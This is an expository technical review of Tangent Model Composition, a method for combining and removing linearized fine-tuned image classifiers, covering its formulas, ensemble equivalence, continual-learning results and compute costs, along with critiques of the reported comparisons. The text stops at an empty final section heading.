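# Tangent Model Composition: Liu and Soatto's Method for Combining and Removing Fine-Tuned Models

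## What a tangent model is and when it can replace ordinary fine-tuning

Tangent Model Composition (TMC) is a method for combining several fine-tuned copies of one neural network into a single network. Tian Yu Liu and Stefano Soatto of the University of California, Los Angeles, presented it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in *Tangent Model Composition for Ensembling and Continual Fine-tuning* (2023). They claim that the combined network takes about as much computation to run as one model, and that a network can learn new tasks one after another without storing examples from the old ones. They also claim that anyone who has kept the separate fine-tuned models can remove one without extra computation and "with no residual effect on the resulting inference". These benefits depend on fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself.

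An image classifier such as ResNet-50, the network used in most of Liu and Soatto's experiments, is a function with tens of millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually train the network once on a large general dataset, often the photograph collection ImageNet, and then continue training it on the smaller dataset they care about, such as pictures of pet breeds. The first stage is called pre-training and the second is called fine-tuning. For each image, the classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the soft-max function turns these logits into probabilities.

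An ensemble is a set of classifiers that process the same image and have their outputs averaged. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than their members because the members' errors partly cancel, but running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one. Averaging the ten sets of weights and running the resulting network once would take far less. With ordinary networks, this isn't guaranteed to work well because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights. Liu and Soatto address this by making the output depend linearly on the weights.

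### The formula

Write w for the pre-trained weights, which stay fixed throughout, and f_w(x) for the logits that the pre-trained network gives on an image x. Let δ be a change to the weights, with one number for each weight. The tangent model is

h(x) = f_w(x) + ∇f_w(x)·δ

The first term is the pre-trained network's output. The Jacobian ∇f_w(x) is a table of how fast each logit changes as each weight changes. Multiplying it by δ gives a first-order estimate of how much the logits would change if the weights moved by δ. Training adjusts only δ.

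A network with a single weight, f_w(x) = w²x, illustrates this. If the pre-trained weight is w = 1, the derivative with respect to w is 2x there, so the tangent model is x + 2xδ, where δ is the change in the weight. At x = 1 and δ = 0.3, the tangent model gives 1.6, while the true network with weight 1.3 gives 1.69. The error is δ²x, which is 0.09 here. It falls to 0.0009 when δ is 0.03 and grows to 1 when δ is 1.

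That error matters less than it seems to, because the two models don't have to use the same δ. If the target output at x = 1 is 1.69, training the tangent model gives δ = 0.345, which hits the target exactly. The tangent model is the one being trained and deployed, so its δ doesn't also have to work in the original network.

The tangent model is linear only in δ and can be as non-linear in the input as the original model. If the toy network were w² sin x, its tangent model would be sin x + 2δ sin x, which is a straight line in δ but still a wave in x. A linearized ResNet can therefore draw complicated boundaries between images. However, it cannot change its features. It can only reweight the derivatives that pre-training fixed, while ordinary fine-tuning changes those derivatives as it goes. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023), a follow-up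 that extends the method to transformers, calls the linearized model "strictly less expressive" than the original. The practical worry behind that phrase is sound, but the phrase is too strong as a general statement, because the toy tangent model can output −x, with δ = −1, and w²x never can.

Linearity in δ also makes training a convex problem, provided the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global one. For the toy model with target 1.69, the tangent loss is (1 + 2δ − 1.69)², which has a single minimum. The ordinary loss, (w² − 1.69)², has two minima, at w = 1.3 and w = −1.3, with a hump between them, so where training ends depends on where it starts.

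Convexity does not by itself mean that there is only one best δ. A network with more weights than training examples usually has a whole flat valley floor of equally good solutions, and Liu and Soatto acknowledge that where training lands on it affects accuracy on new images. A penalty on the size of δ removes the ambiguity. With squared error plus a penalty λ‖δ‖², the unique solution is

δ* = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀ(Y − f_w(X))

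where J stacks the Jacobians of all the training images, I is the identity matrix, Y holds the targets and f_w(X) the pre-trained outputs. The matrix in the brackets has tens of millions of rows, so in practice people approach the solution by gradient descent.

### Computing it in one forward pass

For a 67-class task, ∇f_w(x) is a table with 67 rows and tens of millions of columns, and it differs for each image. The formula uses only the table's product with δ, which is 67 numbers. This Jacobian-vector product is the rate at which the output changes as the weights start to move from w in the direction δ. Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, adapted an older technique of Barak Pearlmutter's to compute it for convolutional networks without forming the table.

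The trick is to send two quantities through the network side by side: the usual activations z and their rate of change, ż. At the input ż is zero, since the image does not depend on the weights. A layer that computes Wz + b passes on

ż_out = ΔW·z + Δb + W·ż

where ΔW and Δb are the parts of δ that belong to that layer. The first two terms are the effect of moving this layer's own weights, and the last carries forward the effect of moving all the earlier ones. A ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, lets ż through where its input is positive and blocks it elsewhere. After the last layer, adding ż to the logits gives h(x).

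The toy network is equivalent to two layers that each multiply by w. At x = 1, w = 1 and δ = 0.3, the first layer outputs z = 1 and ż = 0.3. The second outputs z = 1 and ż = 0.3·1 + 1·0.3 = 0.6. The final sum z + ż is 1.6, as before, and we didn't need to write out the derivative 2wx. Liu and colleagues later derived corresponding rules for the attention and normalization layers of transformers. The modified pass takes up to about twice as much arithmetic as an ordinary one.

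### Where the method came from

Mu and colleagues' tangent model could be computed efficiently but was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. In *LQF* (Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning), Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020) compared the two on ten image datasets and found that the tangent model had a median increase in test error of 47%. Retraining only the network's last layer, the crudest option, gave an increase of 71%. By making three changes to the tangent model, none of them new, they reduced its increase to 12%.

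Their most important change was to replace cross-entropy with squared error, because nothing bounds a linearized network's outputs, and large logits saturate the softmax and stall training. They also used a method called K-FAC to rescale the training steps to suit the curvature of the loss. An ordinary network tends to reach regions of more even curvature as it trains (in one measurement, the ratio of steepest to flattest curvature fell from about 1,482 to 180), but a tangent model keeps the curvature it starts with. The last and smallest change was to swap ReLU for Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of erasing them. With ReLU, a unit that is off at the pre-trained point has a zero derivative, so its weights can't learn.

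TMC keeps a form of squared error. Liu and Soatto found that they could do without Leaky ReLU and K-FAC.

Linearization had also been used to delete data. Earlier work used it to estimate what an ordinary network's weights would have been without certain examples, but the estimate was good only on small datasets. In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) instead trained a linearized network directly. They divided the weights into core weights, trained in the ordinary way on data that nobody will ask to withdraw, and user weights, trained on data that people might withdraw. The user weights enter linearly, exactly as δ does above. Setting them to zero removes all of the user data at once. Removing only some of it is harder. The method estimates the necessary correction in two or three passes over the remaining data, compared with 50 for retraining,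 and then adds random noise to hide whatever the estimate missed. TMC avoids the estimate by giving each portion of the data its own δ. Soatto and Aditya Golatkar co-wrote both the LQF paper and the Mixed-Privacy Forgetting paper, and both also worked on the transformer follow-up.

Linearized fine-tuning is still used to combine models. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) build on it to stop separately trained weight changes from interfering with each other.

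### Accuracy near to and far from pre-training

Liu and Soatto state that their main assumption is that the new task is close to what the network learned in pre-training. Their single-model results look reassuring. When trained on a whole dataset at once, the tangent version of ResNet-50 scores 2.4 points lower than the ordinary one on Caltech-256 (everyday objects), at 86.77% against 89.17%. It scores 0.45 points higher on MIT-67 (indoor scenes), at 77.74% against 77.29%, and 1 point higher on OxfordPets, at 93.68% against 92.68%.

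I would not read the gains as a real advantage.

The results are best read as rough parity between ordinary and tangent models. Liu and Soatto trained the ordinary networks with cross-entropy and plain stochastic gradient descent, but the tangent models with a rescaled squared error and the Adam optimizer. With the smaller ResNet-18, the order on MIT-67 reverses, with 74.40% for ordinary training and 73.61% for the tangent model. Achille and colleagues, who tried several learning rates and kept the best result, got 79.5% on MIT-67 from an ordinary ResNet-50, higher than either of Liu and Soatto's figures.

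All three datasets are also fairly close to ImageNet. The table below adds harder cases, ordered roughly from nearest to farthest. The ResNet-50 columns come from Achille and colleagues, converted from error rates to accuracies. The other columns come from Liu and colleagues, who used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, and tuned either its last seven attention blocks or only its final classification layer.

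| Dataset | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, LQF | ViT-L/16, ordinary | ViT-L/16, tangent | ViT-L/16, final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| MIT-67 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 86.2 | 87.6 | 84.8 | 91.6 | 90.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 80.4 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
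| FGVC-Aircraft | 85.5 | 65.5 | 77.7 | 60.5 | 58.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 90.4 | 72.9 | 75.6 | 71.3 | 57.4 |

In the first four rows, the tangent model matches or beats ordinary fine-tuning with both architectures. On aircraft, it loses by 20 points with the ResNet and 17 with the transformer. Liu and colleagues describe the two methods as highly comparable on average, 85.5% against 84.5%, but that average combines gains of a few points with the large loss on aircraft.

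The last column shows that on the near datasets, retraining only the final layer comes within a point of the tangent transformer and beats or nearly ties ordinary tuning of seven blocks. The pre-trained features were already nearly sufficient for these datasets, so ordinary fine-tuning was more likely to lower accuracy than raise it. On Aircraft, ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy by 19.5 points over the final layer alone, while the tangent model improves it by only 2.3. On cars, the tangent model gains 13.9 points and ordinary fine-tuning gains 18.2, though the ordinary transformer looks under-trained there, since it scores 75.6% where the older and smaller ResNet-50 reached 90.4%. Liu and colleagues used no data augmentation and left the earlier blocks frozen, so the true gap on cars is probably wider than their 4.3 points.

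Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), an independent group at EPFL in Lausanne, tested the closeness assumption more directly in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. They fine-tuned CLIP models, which are pre-trained on images and their captions, in the ordinary way on eight tasks, then put the resulting weight changes into the tangent formula. Accuracy dropped sharply at every model size, so ordinary fine-tuning had not stayed in the region where the linear approximation holds. When they trained the tangent model directly, its accuracy came very close to that of the ordinary model in most cases. The difference between δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.345 in the toy network illustrates the same effect.

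The result does not hold without pre-training. Starting from random weights, the smaller ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5% after ordinary training and 27.8% as a tangent model.

Theory gives one way to say what "close" means. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty of strength λ for leaving the pre-trained weights. Under squared error, they proved that after training time t the weights have moved by at most

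2·L·E·(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Here L measures how steeply the outputs change with the weights, and E is the pre-trained network's error on the new task before fine-tuning. When E is large, the weights may move far from the point where the linear approximation is good. A stronger penalty keeps them closer, but a penalty that is too strong reduces accuracy because the model can no longer fit the task.

Closeness depends on the starting point as much as on the task, so a better starting point helps. Golatkar and colleagues added 30% of the aircraft images to the core data and got a clearly more accurate linearized model than from ImageNet alone. The pre-training objective matters too. Liu and colleagues compared two transformers of the same size, pre-trained on the same ImageNet images. After tangent fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs, the one pre-trained to name the objects reached 90.8%, and the one pre-trained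 to fill in hidden patches reached 62.3%. They concede that only experiment can show whether a given starting point is good enough. Liu and Soatto report a failure on DomainNet, a collection that includes sketches and clip art.

A poor starting point makes the tangent model less accurate, but the model remains exactly linear in δ, however large δ grows and however badly the model classifies aircraft. Combining such models arithmetically requires only this linearity.

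## Why averaging tangent models equals an ensemble, and what it costs

Suppose that T people each fine-tune a tangent model from the same pre-trained weights w and end up with T different weight changes δ₁, …, δ_T. To run the models as an ensemble, they would pass an image through all T of them and average the logits, using weights λ₁, …, λ_T that sum to 1. Every model has the same first term, f_w(x), and the same Jacobian, so both factor out of the average:

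Σ λᵢhᵢ(x) = Σ λᵢ(f_w(x) + ∇f_w(x)·δᵢ) = f_w(x) + ∇f_w(x)·(Σ λᵢδᵢ)

The right-hand side is one tangent model whose weight change is the average of the δᵢ. Liu and Soatto call this averaging TMC. The averaged model gives exactly the same logits as the ensemble on every image, however large the δᵢ are.

For the toy network w²x, again at w = 1 and x = 1, two tangent components with weight changes δ = 0.3 and δ = −0.1 output 1.6 and 0.8, which average to 1.2. The tangent model with the averaged change, δ = 0.1, also outputs 1.2. The ordinary networks with weights 1.3 and 0.9 output 1.69 and 0.81, which average to 1.25, but the network with the averaged weight of 1.1 outputs 1.21. The gap between the averaged output and the output at the averaged weight grows with the square of the distance between the weights. With δ = 3 and δ = −1, the ordinary outputs average 8 and the averaged weight gives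 4, while the tangent models give 3 by both methods.

The λᵢ must sum to 1, although Liu and Soatto state the result for any linear combination. Otherwise the average doesn't contain exactly one copy of f_w(x). For example, adding δ₁ and δ₂ without halving them gives h₁ + h₂ − f_w. The components must also share all of w, including the final classification layer, which Liu and Soatto re-initialize at random to fit the new classes. Components trained from different random layers can't be combined this way.

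Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, found that the derivative at the pre-trained point poorly predicts the effect of combining networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Using CLIP models fine-tuned on six tasks, they added a fifth of one task's weight change to a network fine-tuned on another task, then compared the actual change in the logits with the predicted one. The two had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Taking the derivative at the fine-tuned network instead raised the similarity to 0.95. In the runs they tracked, most of the derivative's turn away from its pre-trained direction happened within the first 50 training steps. A linearized network avoids this problem because its derivative stays the same as the weights change, but on these six tasks linearization lowered single-task accuracy by several points.

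### What Jensen's inequality guarantees

Liu and Soatto also give a guarantee about the combined model's loss. If the loss L is convex in the outputs and no λᵢ is negative, Jensen's inequality gives, for any dataset D,

L(D, Σ λᵢhᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢL(D, hᵢ)

The combined model's loss is never higher than the average of its components' losses, but it can be higher than the better component's loss. In the toy example, with a target of 0.8, the components' squared errors are 0.64 and 0, which average 0.32, and the combined model's squared error is 0.16.

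Under a convex loss, this inequality holds for the averaged logits of any networks, linearized or not. Linearization lets a single network produce those averaged logits.

The bound is also loose when components are trained on different parts of the data, which is where people would most like to rely on it. Both sides measure loss on the same dataset, so a component trained only on kitchens and bedrooms also contributes its loss on airports and libraries. If ten components each have zero loss on their own tenth of the data and a loss of 5 on the rest, the inequality guarantees only that the combined loss is at most 4.5. Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) point out this weakness in a similar bound of their own in *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning*. Their bound covers ordinary networks, but it holds only for a second-order approximation of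 the loss and assumes that the pre-trained weights are a local minimum. They expect it to worsen with each new task, so they add a penalty that keeps each component close to the pre-trained model on data it wasn't trained on.

### Logits of unequal scale

Cross-entropy training doesn't fix the scale of the logits, so one component may produce values several times larger than another's and dominate the average. Suppose three components choose between two classes. Two favor the correct class by 2 logits each, and the third favors the wrong class by 9, so the average favors the wrong class by 1.67. Applying a soft-max to each component's logits before averaging limits how much any one component can contribute. The correct class then receives probabilities of 0.88, 0.88 and almost 0, which average to 0.59, so the ensemble chooses correctly.

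Tangent Model Ensembling (TME) averages the components' outputs after the soft-max. Because the soft-max is non-linear, no single δ reproduces this average, so TME has to run every component. TME is more accurate than TMC in all 25 of Liu and Soatto's main comparisons, by 0.9 points on average.

To recover some of this benefit in a single model, Liu and Soatto train the components with the Rescaled Square Loss. For an image of class y among K classes, it is

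(1/K)·[α(f_y − β)² + Σ_{i≠y} fᵢ²]

where fᵢ is the logit for class i. Training pulls the correct logit toward β and the others toward zero. With α = β = 1 this is ordinary squared error. Liu and Soatto keep α at 1 and set β to 25 when the components have learned different classes, and to 5 when they share the same ones.

β is large because the final layer is random. A component trained on bedrooms still outputs small random values for the kitchen classes. One such value is harmless, but averaging ten components combines ten sets of them. Only one component has learned to recognize a kitchen, and averaging divides its signal by ten, to about 0.1 with β = 1 or 2.5 with β = 25. On MIT-67 split into ten tasks, Liu and Soatto found that the logits for a correct class and another class overlapped heavily at β = 1 and much less at β = 25.

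A large β can't remove every kind of interference. In the closed-form solution for squared error, the learned part of a component's output, including its mistakes, grows in proportion to β. If the bedroom component mistakes a kitchen for a bedroom, raising β increases that error too. Only the random values left over from initialization stay the same size. When the components share classes, a large β hurts because it lowers each component's own accuracy and obscures weak evidence that would have helped the others.

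### The 25 comparisons

Liu and Soatto split each of Caltech-256, MIT-67 and OxfordPets into 5, 10 or 20 parts and trained one component on each part, in three settings. In the first, each part is a random sample of the whole dataset, so the parts share classes. In the second, each part has its own classes, and the combined model's predictions can be any class in the dataset. The third setting is the easiest. It also gives each part its own classes, but the model is told which part an image belongs to, so its predictions are limited to that part's classes. OxfordPets has too few classes to split by class into 20 parts, which leaves 25 comparisons.

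TMC beats the soft-max ensemble of ordinary networks by 4.2 points on average, and TME beats it by 5.1. TMC also beats weight averaging of ordinary networks, the other method that runs a single model, in 24 of the 25 cases and by 6.0 points on average. The table below shows TMC's average lead in points over the soft-max ensemble, computed from Liu and Soatto's results.

| Dataset | Shared classes | Separate classes | Separate classes, part known |
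|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | −1.36 | 2.51 | −0.05 |
| MIT-67 | 11.54 | 12.71 | 4.07 |
| OxfordPets | 3.48 | 1.50 | 1.15 |

MIT-67 accounts for about 82% of the total gain. In the other 16 comparisons, TMC leads by an average of only 1.2 points. It loses five comparisons, all on Caltech-256, though one loss is by 0.01 points, effectively a tie.

Liu and Soatto overstate one set of TMC's margins in the paper's text. They write that, for shared classes, TMC leads weight averaging by 7.04 points, logit averaging by 6.32 and soft-max averaging by 5.21, but those figures match TME's column in their table. TMC's leads are 6.38, 5.66 and 4.56.

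On MIT-67, the ordinary and tangent networks perform about equally well when trained on the whole dataset. When the data is split 20 ways with shared classes, the soft-max ensemble of ordinary networks falls to 55.20% accuracy, while TMC stays at 70.22%. So the ordinary components are much worse at learning from small parts of the data.

Linearization may explain the gain, because a tangent model's fixed features protect it from overfitting a few images. Liu and Soatto attribute part of the gain to this implicit regularization. But the tangent and ordinary models also used different losses and optimizers, as in the single-model results. Liu and Soatto trained both for 50 passes over the data at a fixed batch size, so a network that sees a twentieth of the data also gets a twentieth of the updates. If the ordinary networks' stochastic gradient descent needs more updates than Adam, some of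 those networks were under-trained. Liu and Soatto did not test this by training ordinary networks with Adam and the tangent models' loss, which would have settled the question.

Liu and Soatto also tested a much simpler method, in which they trained only the final classification layer of each component and averaged those layers. The final layer is already linear, so this is a form of TMC, and it takes as much compute to run as one ordinary network. When the components were trained on separate classes, it beat the soft-max ensemble of fully fine-tuned networks on MIT-67 by 2.8 to 4.4 points, so that ensemble is a weak baseline. Full TMC beat the final-layer method by another 8 to 10 points on MIT-67 and nearly 7 on OxfordPets, so the derivatives of the earlier layers help on those datasets. They did not help on Caltech-256, where the final-layer method beat full TMC in all three splits.

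The ordering reverses when the data is far from the pre-training data. On DomainNet, with one component for each of six visual styles, the soft-max ensemble of ordinary networks had an average accuracy of 57.13%, compared with 46.75% for TMC and 39.17% for TME. Plain weight averaging of the ordinary networks also reached 46.75%, and its forward pass takes less computation than TMC's.

### Adding weight changes in CLIP

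Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared ordinary and linearized networks without the mismatch in training. They studied task arithmetic, which edits a network by adding or subtracting the weight changes learned on different tasks. They fine-tuned both kinds of CLIP network on eight tasks, using the same loss, optimizer and schedule. They then added the eight weight changes together and multiplied the sum by a single coefficient tuned on held-out data. A coefficient of 1/8 would give the plain average.

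The linearized networks were more accurate at all three model sizes, averaging 76.5% against 71.4% on the smallest, 81.3% against 75.5% on the middle one, and 88.5% against 85.1% on the largest. This is better evidence that linearization itself helps than the MIT-67 result is, but the baseline combines the weights of ordinary networks rather than ensembling their outputs.

Linearity alone doesn't explain the gain. On an image from task A, the combined tangent model adds the output change due to δ_A to the changes due to all the other δ's, and linearity doesn't keep those other changes small. For that, each δ must have little effect on other tasks' images, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. They found that it comes from pre-training and is stronger in linearized networks. When they started from random weights, the combined tangent models scored between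 3.8% and 6.1%, about the level of guessing.

They also repeated the experiment with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet labels, which is closer to Liu and Soatto's setup than CLIP is, and there linearization did worse. The combined linearized network scored 41.8% and the combined ordinary one 54.9%. The linearized network kept more of its components' accuracy after combination, 66.1% against 52.2%, but those components were less accurate to begin with.

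### How much a tangent pass costs

Liu and Soatto claim that TMC cuts the compute needed to run an ensemble by a factor of 2.5 to 10, based on the number of forward passes. An ensemble of T ordinary networks needs T passes. By their count, a tangent model needs at most two, however many components it combines, so the reduction is 5/2 = 2.5 times with five components and 20/2 = 10 times with twenty.

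The estimate of two passes is probably too low for a fully linearized network. An ordinary layer computes one large matrix product, Wz. By the layer rule in the previous section, a tangent model computes three: Wz, ΔW·z and W·ż. According to the documentation for JAX, a software library that computes such derivatives, the whole calculation takes about three times the arithmetic of the original function, but at a fixed point the Jacobian-vector product alone takes about one extra evaluation. The lower estimate may come from that second figure.

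Published figures for the overhead of linearization vary accordingly. Porrello and colleagues put a linearized pass at three times an ordinary one, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put it at two to three times. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of double in its main text, but its timings on an A100 graphics processor depend on the model. Linearization raised the time from 160 to 320 milliseconds on a small vision transformer (2 times) and from 364 to 1,152 milliseconds on a large one (3.2 times). Peak memory rose by only 10 to 13%.

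If TMC takes as much compute as three forward passes, its saving over an ensemble of ordinary networks falls to 1.7 times with five components and 6.7 times with twenty, and disappears with three. TMC takes less compute if only the last few layers are trainable, because ż stays at zero until the first layer whose weights change. According to Liu and Soatto, TME takes twice as much compute as an ordinary ensemble.

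Sommariva and colleagues try to remove the overhead. Their method, DELTA, trains two networks together on each task, a linearized teacher and an ordinary student. The student learns the task while matching the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer. At each step, the method multiplies both networks' weight changes by the same random number between 0.5 and 1 before comparing them, so that the student copies how the teacher responds to scaling as well as its final output. A further penalty discourages weight changes that would strongly affect results on a broad sample of other images. After training, only the student remains, and it takes the usual amount of compute to run.

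On the same eight tasks, with the smallest CLIP model, the combined students scored 88.3%, compared with 78.9% for plain linearized fine-tuning and 73.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Using a separate network for each task averaged 92.8%. The students scored the same when the coefficient was fixed at 1 instead of tuned, while ordinary fine-tuning fell to 32.0%.

Much of that gain comes from the penalty rather than from copying a linear teacher. The linearized method in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement*, which uses a similar penalty, reached 86.1%, although it needs statistics from the other tasks. When Sommariva and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time, the penalty alone came closest to the full method. Copying the teacher mattered most for linearity, which they measured as the gap between the average of the students' outputs and the output of a model with their averaged weights. In the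 toy example, this is the gap between 1.25 and 1.21.

DELTA moves the extra computation to training. The DELTA paper describes training time as about three times that of ordinary fine-tuning, but its measurements give 3.9 times on the small model and 3.6 on the large one. DELTA is also less effective than the penalized linearized methods at subtracting a task. Its gap is close to zero but not zero, so a DELTA student behaves approximately like an ensemble, while an averaged tangent model equals one exactly.

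## Continual learning without stored examples: the claims and the re-tests

In continual learning, data arrives in batches called tasks, and a model has to learn each new task while staying accurate on the old ones. Ordinary training does this badly because fitting the new task changes weights that the old tasks depend on, and nothing in the new data corrects those changes. The resulting loss of accuracy is called catastrophic forgetting. In an example from Porrello and colleagues, a vision transformer reached 87.19% accuracy on the indoor-scene dataset MIT-67 when trained on all 67 classes together, but 18.85% after training on ten groups of classes in turn.

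A common remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old images that the network trains on alongside the new ones. Replay roughly doubles the computation in each training step and is impossible if the old images must be deleted. TMC needs no buffer because each task has its own δ, so training one component can't damage another. It also avoids the extra batch of old images, but a tangent pass takes two to three times the arithmetic of an ordinary one, which cancels the saving.

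### Three settings

The three ways of splitting the data in the ensemble experiments correspond to three standard settings for continual learning. Suppose a network first learns to recognize bedrooms and kitchens, then airports and libraries.

In task-incremental learning, the user tells the network that a photo belongs to the second task, so it only has to choose between airport and library. In class-incremental learning, the user doesn't identify the task, so the network has to choose among all four classes. In data-incremental learning, the classes stay the same and only the images are new, as when one batch of photos of all four places arrives this month and another arrives next month.

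Class-incremental learning is the hardest setting because the network has to tell apart classes it never saw together. Liu and Soatto use "data-incremental" and "domain-incremental" interchangeably, but "domain-incremental" usually implies that the kind of image changes, for instance from photographs to sketches. Their data-incremental tasks are random samples of a single dataset, which is much easier.

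### One running average

After training the component for task t, the learner updates a stored average:

δ̄_t = (1/t)·δ_t + ((t − 1)/t)·δ̄_{t−1}

On the third task, the update adds a third of δ₃ to two thirds of the average of δ₁ and δ₂, which gives the plain average of all three. The learner can then delete δ₃, so memory doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Liu and Soatto describe the memory needed as that of a single model, but running a tangent model takes two sets of weights, w and δ̄. A learner that deletes the components also can't remove one from the average later.

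These coefficients give every task equal weight. Liu and Soatto expect other choices to work better when the tasks differ in size, but they leave this to future work.

Each component starts from δ = 0 and is trained only on its own task's images. Twenty hospitals could therefore each train one at the same time and share only the weight changes, and the order in which these were combined would not affect the average.

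Liu and Soatto also tested a sequential version, TMC-Seq, which starts each component from the current average instead of from zero. The starting point matters even though the problem is convex, because many values of δ can fit the same images equally well. Gradient descent doesn't change δ in directions that the new images don't constrain, so different starting points lead to different solutions.

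Suppose a model has three adjustable numbers and three tasks, each of which requires a different number to be 1. Parallel training gives the components (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In sequential training, the second component starts at (1, 0, 0) and ends at (1, 1, 0), so the average becomes (1, 1/2, 0). The third component starts at that average and ends at (1, 1/2, 1), which makes the final average (1, 1/2, 1/3). Every component fits its own task perfectly in both versions, but the sequential average gives the first task three times as much weight as the third.

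The experiments are consistent with this explanation. When the tasks had separate classes, TMC was much more accurate than TMC-Seq, which Liu and Soatto attribute to a bias toward earlier tasks. When the tasks shared classes, what TMC-Seq retained from earlier tasks was useful, and it did slightly better than TMC, by 0.28 points on MIT-67 split into four. A penalty on the size of δ would make the solution unique, so TMC and TMC-Seq would reach the same solution if training ran to convergence.

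### The 13 comparisons

Liu and Soatto compared TMC with other continual learning methods in 13 experiments: six class-incremental, six task-incremental and one data-incremental. The strongest competing method in the class- and task-incremental experiments was Transfer without Forgetting (TwF), which replays 300 stored images and penalizes the network when the features in its layers drift from those of the pre-trained network. The table gives accuracies in percent and also includes the simple method from the previous section, which trains and averages only the final classification layers.

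| Dataset and number of tasks | TMC, class-incremental | TwF, class-incremental | Final layer only, class-incremental | TMC, task-incremental | TwF, task-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, 5 | 84.82 | 81.34 | 85.30 | 94.33 | 94.38 |
| Caltech-256, 10 | 82.37 | 77.03 | 83.43 | 96.03 | 95.74 |
| Caltech-256, 20 | 78.66 | 72.44 | 79.13 | 97.22 | 96.59 |
| MIT-67, 5 | 69.43 | 68.33 | 61.50 | 91.27 | 88.22 |
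| MIT-67, 10 | 64.53 | 64.21 | 54.53 | 94.45 | 92.13 |
| MIT-67, 20 | 48.98 | 56.29 | 40.05 | 97.71 | 95.67 |

In the class-incremental setting, TMC beats TwF by 1.53 points on average, leading by 5.0 points on Caltech-256 and trailing by 2.0 on MIT-67. On Caltech-256, averaging only the final layers beats TwF by more than TMC does, so TMC's lead there does not come from linearizing the rest of the network. On MIT-67, linearizing the earlier layers does help, but TMC only narrowly beats TwF with five and ten tasks and loses by 7.31 points with twenty. Two other replay methods also beat TMC with twenty tasks.

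TMC probably falls behind because no component trains on classes from different tasks together. If the 67 classes are divided as evenly as possible, about 19% of all pairs of classes fall within the same task when there are five tasks, and under 4% when there are twenty. To distinguish classes from different tasks, TMC has to rely on the pre-trained features and on the components' scores being comparable. A replay method trains on old and new classes together, even if it has only a few images of each old class.

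The buffers were also small. A buffer of 300 images holds about one per class on Caltech-256 and four or five per class on MIT-67. Liu and Soatto did not test larger buffers, so their results show that TMC can compete with a small amount of replay, not that it makes replay unnecessary.

TMC's advantage over methods that store no examples is much larger. In the class-incremental setting, it beats the best of these, TwF without a buffer, by 14.48 points on average.

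In the task-incremental setting, TMC leads TwF by 1.38 points on average and trails it only on Caltech-256 with five tasks, by 0.05 points. Accuracy rises with the number of tasks because the model chooses among fewer classes in each one. Stored images improve TwF by only about 1 point on average in this setting, compared with 13 in the class-incremental setting.

The only data-incremental comparison used a ResNet-18 on MIT-67, split into four random parts. TMC scored 71.82%. The best competing method, DLCFT, scored 70.55% with 500 stored images, and ordinary training on one part after another scored 63.48%. Joint training reached 74.40% with an ordinary network and 73.61% with a tangent model, so splitting the data lowered the tangent model's accuracy by only 1.8 points. DLCFT also trains a linearized network, so linearization alone can't explain TMC's 1.27-point lead.

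Overall, TMC beats every rival in 11 of the 13 experiments.

### Tests close to ImageNet and far from it

Outside those 13 experiments, Liu and Soatto tested class-incremental learning on TinyImageNet, where TMC scored 57.6% with five tasks and 53.1% with ten. The next best method from the same pre-trained starting point, FeTrIL, scored 44.1% and 36.1%, so TMC led it by 15.3 points on average.

TinyImageNet, however, consists of 200 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The ResNet-50 had been pre-trained on ImageNet with labels, so it had probably already learned to recognize most of these classes. The test is therefore weak evidence about learning new ones. It also put FeTrIL at a disadvantage, because all the tasks were the same size, while FeTrIL's first task usually contains half of the data. In its usual setup, without ImageNet pre-training, FeTrIL scored 54.8%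 and 53.1%, so with ten tasks it equaled TMC.

DomainNet, whose six visual styles range from photographs to quick drawings, is the opposite case. TMC only tied there with weight averaging of ordinary networks and scored more than 10 points below those networks' soft-max ensemble, as the previous section showed.

Much of the accuracy loss occurred before any averaging. A single tangent component, tested on the style it was trained on, was on average 10 points less accurate than an ordinary network. The gap was 3.1 points for photographs, the style closest to ImageNet, and 14.5 for sketches. Liu and Soatto attribute this to over-regularization, meaning that linearization keeps the model too close to features that don't suit the new images.

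TMC and weight averaging tied on average only because their differences across image types roughly cancelled out. TMC was 11 points better on quick drawings and 4.5 better on photographs, but 8.5 worse on sketches and 5 worse on clip art.

### The re-test with a vision transformer

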